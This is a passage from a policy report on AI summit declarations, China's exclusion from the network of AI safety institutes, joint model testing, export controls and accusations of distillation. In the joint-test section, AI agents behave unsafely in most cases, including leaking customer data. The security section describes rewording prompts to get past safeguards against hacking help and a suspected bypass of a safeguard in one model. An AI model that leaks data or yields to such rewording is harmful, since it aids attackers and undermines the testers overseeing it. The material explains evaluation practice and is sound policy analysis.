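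Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* goes further and claims that China sent no delegation because of the holiday. The Chinese science ministry contradicts this in an account that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance published as *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). According to the ministry, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. Officials from the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended, and Chen held talks with other delegations.

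These reports are compatible if a small official delegation came while most of the Chinese companies and researchers who might have joined it stayed home. NDTV had expected the chair and vice chair of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, to attend, but the ministry's account mentions neither. China therefore took part in the plenary but had very little presence elsewhere at a summit that drew hundreds of thousands of people.

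The holiday is a good explanation for the low turnout, but probably not a complete one. A vice minister again led China's delegation, after a vice premier had led it in Paris. The United States also sent someone less senior than before, though, with Michael Kratsios of the White House replacing Vance. Perrigo calls China India's "strategic adversary", and Nolan reported that during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI efforts. Some Chinese observers may also have expected little from the event. ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026) quotes one online commentator who called it a "giant tech carnival".

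Attendance at the February summit is a poor measure of influence on the text. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, the EU's Council circulated a revised draft, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of endorsers. Any government that wanted different wording therefore had to ask for it before then.

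China had at least one opportunity to do so. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University served as the Chinese expert in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". According to the ministry's account, he took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. There is no record of China playing a comparable role at Bletchley Park or in Seoul. However, his group's chapter of the declaration is about energy use and affordable systems, and the ministry's account does not list which of his recommendations India accepted.

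### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration?

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's signatories range from 81 to 92. When India announced the declaration on 21 February, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the 88 signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many reports shortened this to "88 countries".

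More governments joined afterwards. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU a few days later. In March, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, gave a total of 91. The longest list, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The figure of 81 in the headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) seems to be a mistake, since the article itself gives 88.

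China and the United States both endorsed the text, as did Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Governments this different could probably all agree to it because it required so little of them.

### Severe risks in the four texts

One can compare the summit texts by what they contain on severe risks from frontier AI, the subject that the series began with.

| Text | Endorsed by | Severe risks from frontier AI | What governments planned to do about them |
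|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Identify shared risks, gather evidence and develop domestic policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Identify thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit |
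| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries and two regional unions at first, including China but not the US or Britain | No specific danger; AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | No thresholds |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations, including China and the US | "Potential security aspects" | Recognise the importance of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policies |

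The summit texts became more specific between Bletchley Park and Seoul and much less specific afterwards. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains the proposals on thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

One sentence in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration closely resembles one in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley Park, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance might be a coincidence, but if the drafters worked from the older text, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and removed the reference to addressing the risks. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere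 in the New Delhi Declaration.

Under the Seoul statement, governments were supposed to help define the point at which a model's capabilities, such as giving usable help with making a nerve agent, make the risk severe. Under the New Delhi Declaration, they can consult the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practices for securing AI systems. These might help a government test a model for such capabilities, but no government has undertaken to decide which result would be too dangerous.

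Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the New Delhi Declaration was binding, although the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley one. The loss of the specific task and date that ministers had set themselves in Seoul mattered more.

The later texts became weaker on frontier risks but gained content on other subjects. Paris was the first summit to discuss AI's energy use, according to the BBC, and the New Delhi Declaration deals with affordable access, open-source applications, retraining workers and shared research infrastructure. Some critics of the earlier summits saw this as progress. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" framing, though they thought Paris had wasted an opportunity in other respects. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company,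 told Perrigo that she liked India's decision to treat welfare and happiness as serious subjects.

### Did more members make the texts weaker?

The numbers seem to support this explanation, since twenty-seven countries produced the most specific of the four texts and ninety produced the vaguest. A text that needs every government's approval can contain only what the most reluctant one will accept, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant government.

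About as many governments signed at Bletchley Park as in Seoul, so the number of signatories cannot explain why the Seoul statement is more specific. China signed only the Bletchley statement, and its absence from the Seoul one may have made agreement easier. But the ministers in Seoul also had six more months to work and could build on what governments had already agreed at Bletchley Park, so comparing the two statements cannot separate these causes.

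The membership lists also weaken the explanation. Of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Wider membership can explain why the Seoul signatories' plan for thresholds is missing from a text meant for everyone, but they could still have presented proposals in a separate text, as smaller groups had done at both Bletchley Park and Seoul.

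The company commitments are a better test of whether wider membership weakened the summits' results, because governments did not have to agree on them. In Seoul, companies had promised limits on risk, but in New Delhi they promised only usage data and better language testing. Perrigo found no overt mention in the New Delhi commitments of earlier attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. The number of governments at the summit can hardly have caused this change, so something else must have moved the agenda away from frontier risks.

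#### The hosts' economic aims

One likely cause is that the hosts had other goals for their summits. The summits had dropped "safety" from their names at least eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The second was called the "AI Seoul Summit", and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, as published by the Australian government, calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Policymakers told Nolan that Paris began the shift from governance to commerce. Macron defended regulation there but also called for less red tape.

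India was more open about its priorities. It aimed to move the global discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India over the next two years. A host seeking investment from AI companies has less reason to spend the week discussing when governments should stop their products. Perrigo compared both summits to trade fairs.

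#### The change of American policy

The United States signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris statement under Trump. The new US policy is a weak explanation for the Paris wording, because the EU's member states approved the text less than three weeks after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The statement's title also kept the two adjectives that Washington had reportedly questioned.

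American policy explains more about the New Delhi declaration. The text omits "sustainable" and "inclusive", the words reportedly at issue in Paris, as well as "governance" and "regulation". It also recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Kratsios could therefore tell the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", while his government endorsed the declaration. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign, and had good reason to want an American signature this time. The text suits the American position well, although no published account shows that American negotiators asked for these omissions.

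Britain's behaviour also suggests that the politics had changed. It refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text was unclear on governance and weak on national security. A year later in New Delhi, it endorsed a declaration that mentions neither by name. The government may have lowered its standards for such texts, or its stated objections may not have been its only reasons for refusing. The United States also signed in New Delhi, which may have made Britain's decision easier, although Downing Street had insisted in Paris that its position had nothing to do with Washington.

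#### China's part in the change

There is little evidence that China weakened the texts. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so it does not object to such language in principle. In New Delhi, Chen spoke of AI's "risks and challenges", using a word that the New Delhi declaration avoids. He devoted more of his speech to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which China had also asked for at Bletchley Park. India and many of the new signatories wanted much the same thing, so China would not have had to push for it.

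The hosts' economic aims best explain the change in Paris, and the American position probably reinforced them in New Delhi. The larger membership made it harder to return to the subject of severe risks, but it did not start the move away from it. Removing China from the signatories would therefore not have restored the thresholds, and it would have left out one of the two countries where companies build most frontier models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that these systems come from the United States, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else", so an agreement on their risks depends far more on those two governments than on the other 88 countries that endorsed the declaration.

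## The testing network that China does not belong to

### From the Seoul annex to a network of institutes

While the summit declarations moved away from severe risks, a smaller group of governments kept working on how to measure them. In May 2024, in a session without China, their leaders adopted the annex known as the Seoul Statement of Intent, which set the goal of an international network on the science of AI safety. AI safety institutes and similar government offices founded the network at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024.

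The ten founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that this list closely follows the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, and Kenya was not a signatory. Kenya's membership shows that the governments from the leaders' session could admit a country that had not been there.

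In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common ways to test it, agree on how to interpret the tests, and share information and tools with partners "in all regions of the world". Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can join without promising to share any particular result.

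The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which had also been dropped from the names of the summits and the American institute.

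The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). India announced its own institute in January 2025 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025) but is not a member either, so having an institute is evidently not enough to join.

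### How the members test a model together

The institutes divide the work of a joint test among themselves. One example is the third test, published in July 2025, which is the largest described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

The network's members begin by choosing a risk. For the third test they chose AI agents, systems that plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out, often with little human oversight. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

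The members then agree on the tasks. For fraud and leaks they assembled about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, some of them from France and Kenya. A task might, for example, give an agent access to a customer database and an email account to test whether it sends a customer's address to a stranger who asks for it. Several institutes translated the material so members could test in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Mandarin was included although no Chinese institute took part.

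The members then ran the tests, using two models as agents and two others to judge whether the agents had behaved safely. People who knew the languages checked these judgments, because a model can make mistakes when it judges another model.

In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of cases. The best rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the best rates were about 99 per cent. The members warn that the dataset was small and that the two tests used different models, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The judges disagreed with the human checkers in 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

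In the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models a set of public hacking exercises. They found that faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed. A low score may therefore reflect a broken test, so it would be dangerous for a government to treat it as proof that a model can't hack.

The institutes need each other most when comparing results. In the pilot test of autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They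 found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

A difference of six points matters little on a test of school mathematics. But the ministers in Seoul had wanted common thresholds for severe risks, and a difference of that size could put the same model above the threshold in one country and below it in another. China and the members of the network have no joint procedure for finding out why their figures differ.

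The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not among the participants listed for the third test. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also does not list it as a participant in the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The United States has not left the network, however. Its standards agency, NIST, published the members' agreed principles on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members can evidently choose which projects to join, and China could do the same if it were a member.

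### What the members publish and what they keep

Anyone in Beijing can read the network's principles for good evaluations, its reports on joint tests and the guidance for outside evaluators that it completed in July 2026. The guidance covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark, how to get the best performance out of a model and what to record. China's exclusion has therefore not kept it from learning the network's basic methods.

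The members withhold some details of their tests. The report on the third test labels the models A to F, so readers learn that one agent was much less safe than another but not which company made it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that the members had still not agreed on what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold data on weapons or cyberattacks and the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, because these could help an attacker.

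The most sensitive material doesn't normally pass through the network. Companies that let a government test a model before its release do so under separate arrangements with that government's institute. Adan and colleagues advised against extending these arrangements to the whole network, because some members have weaker computer security and because companies might stop cooperating if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

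Britain's place in the network does not guarantee it access to new American models. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Washington withdrew the request in October, as The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing* reports. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

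If the network's coordinator can lose access in this way, a Chinese member could hardly expect access to unreleased American models. A seat would give China a say in the methods, some of the code and logs behind the published figures, and regular contact with the people who do the testing. For Meridia, the invented country whose grid operator never learned of a weakness in its software, that contact might matter more than the code and logs. The institute that found the weakness would at least know whom to call, though it would have no obligation to do so.

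### How a country joins

When it started, the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Adan and colleagues described it as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right. It had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. The press release for the San Francisco meeting called the ten members "initial", which suggested that more would follow.

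In practice the existing members must decide among themselves whom to admit, and any member that objects strongly can probably block an invitation. This informality makes it easy to leave a country out, because nobody has to reject an application or give reasons. The network's mission statement, the announcement of its new name and the British account of its 2026 meeting in Seoul don't mention China.

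At first, China's lack of a national AI safety institute explained its absence. According to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, called for one in July 2024 so that China could take part in the growing network. Before the San Francisco meeting, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists, which would have included them separately from their government.

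This explanation stopped being convincing in February 2025, when China launched CnAISDA. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the launch as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions of AI safety. Almost a year and a half after the launch, the network still had the same members.

### What CnAISDA is

Singer and colleagues base their study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and media reports. They describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and, to a lesser extent, advises the government. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

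Besides Tsinghua, the coalition includes two government-backed research centres, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also includes two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which promotes industry and offers services to military manufacturers. Singer and colleagues are surprised that the Center is included, and think it may provide administrative support or argue for development against the safety researchers.

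Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's AI safety institute. Making CnAISDA a coalition spared the government from choosing between them, but left unclear who is in charge. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who presented CnAISDA in Paris, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government gave that support, though they consider the state planning commission a possibility.

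CnAISDA doesn't appear to test models itself. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls it a loose network without a secretariat or an executive body. But its members CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all evaluated models. Some Chinese tests cover the same risks as Western ones, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous chemical. Others check for political content that the Chinese government considers harmful. The quality of the work is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

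The proposals CnAISDA presented at its launch overlap a good deal with the network's original purpose. CnAISDA called for common ways of sharing good practice between safety institutes, within a system centred on the United Nations. It also proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or endanger human survival. This second proposal is close to the task in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not sign. CnAISDA is not the Chinese government, but its proposals make it less likely that Beijing stayed out of the statement because it opposed thresholds in principle.

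In July 2025 CnAISDA used the World AI Conference in Shanghai to meet foreign counterparts. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), published in AI Frontiers, reports that Chinese companies also renewed a set of safety commitments there under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had signed the first version but was not among the signatories of the second. Elmgren, Singer and Guest also found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. CnAISDA can evidently bring companies together, but it has not shown that it can make them keep their commitments.

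### Is it a counterpart?

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, its tasks include evaluating American and "adversary" AI systems, and it works with developers through voluntary agreements. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. CnAISDA is weaker than these two mainly because it lacks testers, money and a clear official position.

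| | British AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misuse | Evaluates American and foreign systems, especially for risks to national security | Represents China abroad and advises its government |
| Staff and money | More than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year | Part of the Commerce Department | Apparently no separate staff or budget in mid-2025 |
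| Access to models | Voluntary access before release, within limits set by Washington | Voluntary agreements with developers | Does no testing itself, though several member institutions do |
| Authority to sign | Government body and founding member of the network | Government body and founding member of the network | Has government support, but its power to commit the state is unclear |

CnAISDA distributes its work among existing institutions, but that alone would not keep it out of the network. Canada and France do the same, and Singapore gave the role to a centre at one of its universities. The network's founding text contains only plans, so CnAISDA would not need the power to conclude treaties to join on the same terms as other members. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, in a note added in August 2025, calls CnAISDA China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

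CnAISDA could fairly easily be seated in the network as a representative, but it is less certain that it could do a member's work. During the pilot test, specialists from the three institutes met every week and searched each other's code for errors. CnAISDA has no employees, so one of its members would have to do the testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could do it, and CnAISDA could appoint one of them for each project. The network's other members would still want to know whether the appointed institution could share its logs without asking a ministry first.

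### Proposals for partial access

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership for the network. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and full access to shared material. Associate members could join working groups and see some of the material, but would not vote. Observers, which might be companies, universities or individuals, would contribute to particular projects. The network has not announced any such levels and lists only its ten members.

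Under this plan China could become an associate member. Adan and colleagues compare this to Bletchley Park, where Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings. Chinese state media objected strongly to that arrangement, and Beijing might well refuse a lower rank than Kenya's or Singapore's because China has far more frontier developers than either. The existing members would also have to agree on which material an associate may see, and they have not yet agreed on what evaluators in general should share.

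A more modest option is to admit Chinese institutions or scientists as observers without admitting the government. The candidates in 2024 included Yao, Zhang, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Scientists can discuss methods without negotiating for their country, which makes this option easier for both sides to accept. But they can't promise that Chinese companies will open their models to testing or that officials will act on a warning. The launch of CnAISDA has also made the option more awkward, since inviting its members one by one would bypass the body that China created to represent them.

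Adan and colleagues also suggest temporary working groups, each with a single project. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and nobody would have to expel a member. The Mandarin part of a future agent test would be a suitable start, since Chinese testers could write realistic tasks and check whether the judging models interpreted the answers correctly. But even ordinary testing can reveal how to draw hidden abilities out of a model. Members would have to choose tasks for which this does not matter, and these are usually not the ones that concern governments most.

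Another possibility is to exchange methods but not results. Adan and colleagues consider several kinds of information fairly safe to share:

- how a country set up its institute
- which models it thinks need testing, and for what
- software for running evaluations
- definitions of an AI incident

China could receive and provide all this without joining anything, but the pilot test shows the limit of the idea. Suppose a British and a Chinese institute try the same open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on 200 public hacking exercises. The British count 48 successes and the Chinese 62. Both believe they followed the agreed method until they read each other's logs and discover that the British software had cut the model off too early in 14 exercises. Without the results, they would not have learned that their methods differed.

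In this example the results would be harmless to share, because the model and the exercises are already public. It would therefore make more sense to separate public material from secret material than to separate methods from results. Chinese testers could then share both methods and results when the material is public. The network's own pilot met this condition, since it used an open model and published benchmarks.

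Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. Chinese experts could then discuss what to measure, and how, without China joining the network. But the panel assesses evidence, so it would still depend on the institutes for much of the testing.

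Individual members can work with Chinese organisations without waiting for any of these plans. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations in the past, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in AI systems, according to Singer and colleagues. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reports that Kenya, another member, has signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. Such cooperation needs only two willing partners, but factors outside their control can make it difficult. For example, the US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed organisations.

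## Obstacles on the Western side: security, export controls and sanctions

### What a test result can give away

Safety testers try to make a model misbehave and record how they do it. These records can help anyone who wants to cause the same misbehaviour, so governments that are willing to sign a declaration with China may still hesitate to test models with China.

Suppose a model refuses 96 of a tester's 100 requests for help with breaking into computers, but only 30 after the tester rewords them. A report that the safeguards are weak warns every user and gives an attacker very little help. If the report also describes the kind of wording that gets through, the attacker has less to search for. The full transcripts contain both the method of attack and the model's answers.

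Test methods can also help a rival improve its own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators use this instruction to find the limits of a model's abilities, but it also made models better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. A developer who wants a dangerous capability can use even the test scores alone to measure progress towards it.

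The paper has 22 authors, none at a Chinese institution. It describes four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation may make AI systems everywhere more capable, or help the rival catch up. It may expose other secrets, since a realistic study of AI attacks on a power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid. A partner may also abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues then assess four kinds of safety work for these dangers.

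| Kind of work | Main dangers | What rivals could share more safely |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | States may bend the standards to their own advantage | Safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, reviews of published research |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Checks limited to agreed facts, using openly published tools |
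| Shared computers and software | Others may use them to build stronger or harmful systems, or tamper with them | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations of models | Testers may reveal how to draw out hidden abilities, or knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Tests for false or biased content, research on making tests reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues consider the first two kinds of work easier for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not advise against the other two. Their ranking rests on judgement and leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so it cannot show which projects are worth their risks. It also groups very different tests together. A test for biased answers in Mandarin and a test of hacking skills are both evaluations, but only the second produces something an attacker would want.

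Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safeguards are harder to explain safely, because explaining a repair usually requires describing the flaw, which other models may still have.

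Members of the testing network withhold some of this material even from one another, so the security concern is more than a pretext for excluding China. But the concern applies to particular findings, and much less to the talks on priorities that China missed in Seoul.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to respond to a suspected weakness in one AI model's safeguards. It ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to a company statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers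 by nationality.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to fewer users with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

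Officials may have had other motives. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The Pentagon's chief information officer publicly supported putting national security first and taunted the company about its planned stock market listing. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of the decision was about the safeguard.

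National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on the chips and tools needed to build such models.

The directive probably changed less for China than for America's allies. American AI companies already restricted access by region, and Chinese developers who got around those limits did so without permission. But a British bank or a Japanese ministry could lawfully use Fable 5 until the order subjected it to the same restrictions as a customer in Beijing. Semafor reported massive disruption for companies and governments outside the United States, and found that the episode strengthened an existing desire to rely less on American technology. Three months later, Washington gave allies another reason for concern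 when it asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

It also gave Beijing an argument, which Xi Jinping made in July when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Meanwhile, Chinese officials and executives promoted their free models to developing countries. But Semafor's reporter met many officials who distrusted Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed their training data and the answers on sensitive topics leaned towards Beijing's views.

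### The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it is a normal technique when the developer owns the stronger model or has permission to use it.

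On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models without permission on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the brand name of Zhipu AI. The agencies allege that the companies broke the developers' terms of use by making millions of requests to American models, partly through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from.

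The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders. They see it as a security issue as well as a commercial one, because better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

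China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, since American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports that the ministry was still willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

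The ministry's comparison is not quite fair. Chinese developers of open-weight models let others adapt their models, whereas the American companies say their terms forbid what the agencies describe. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, so the dispute is mainly about permission. The ministry addressed this when it called the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair, but disliking a supplier's terms does not give a company the right to ignore them.

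Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complained that the agencies had provided no evidence for their claims. The advisory lists the models and skills that each company allegedly copied, and the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) found it more detailed than earlier accusations. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the dates or the list must be inaccurate, although this does not disprove the broader accusation.

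The dispute makes joint testing harder because testers and copiers both send a model many questions and keep the answers. An American company might reasonably fear that a Chinese institute would pass the test transcripts to a Chinese developer. But the testing network's largest joint exercise used about 1,500 tasks for fraud and data leaks, while the agencies describe copying that involved millions of requests. A company could therefore reduce the risk by limiting the number of questions and withholding the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. This would make copying much less worthwhile, but a single answer about a cyberattack could still be dangerous.

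### Chip controls and the rule on renting computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which manages export controls within the US Commerce Department, imposed the main US controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022, citing China's military modernisation (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*). A year later, it extended them to chips sent to third countries for companies headquartered in China.

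Chinese companies could apparently still rent access to American chips that they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of these chips, and companies in China used them over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this arrangement appeared to comply with the law, at least as Washington was enforcing it.

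In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China, moving to case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It later tightened its policy on renting access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

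The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, since newer chips have more computing power and fewer are needed to reach the threshold.

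For example, a data centre that rents 700 H200 chips to a company in Hangzhou is under the limit, but if it adds another 100 to the rental it needs a licence, even though the chips were already in the building. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that splitting the chips between two linked data centres would not help, because the rule counts their computing power together. Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence.

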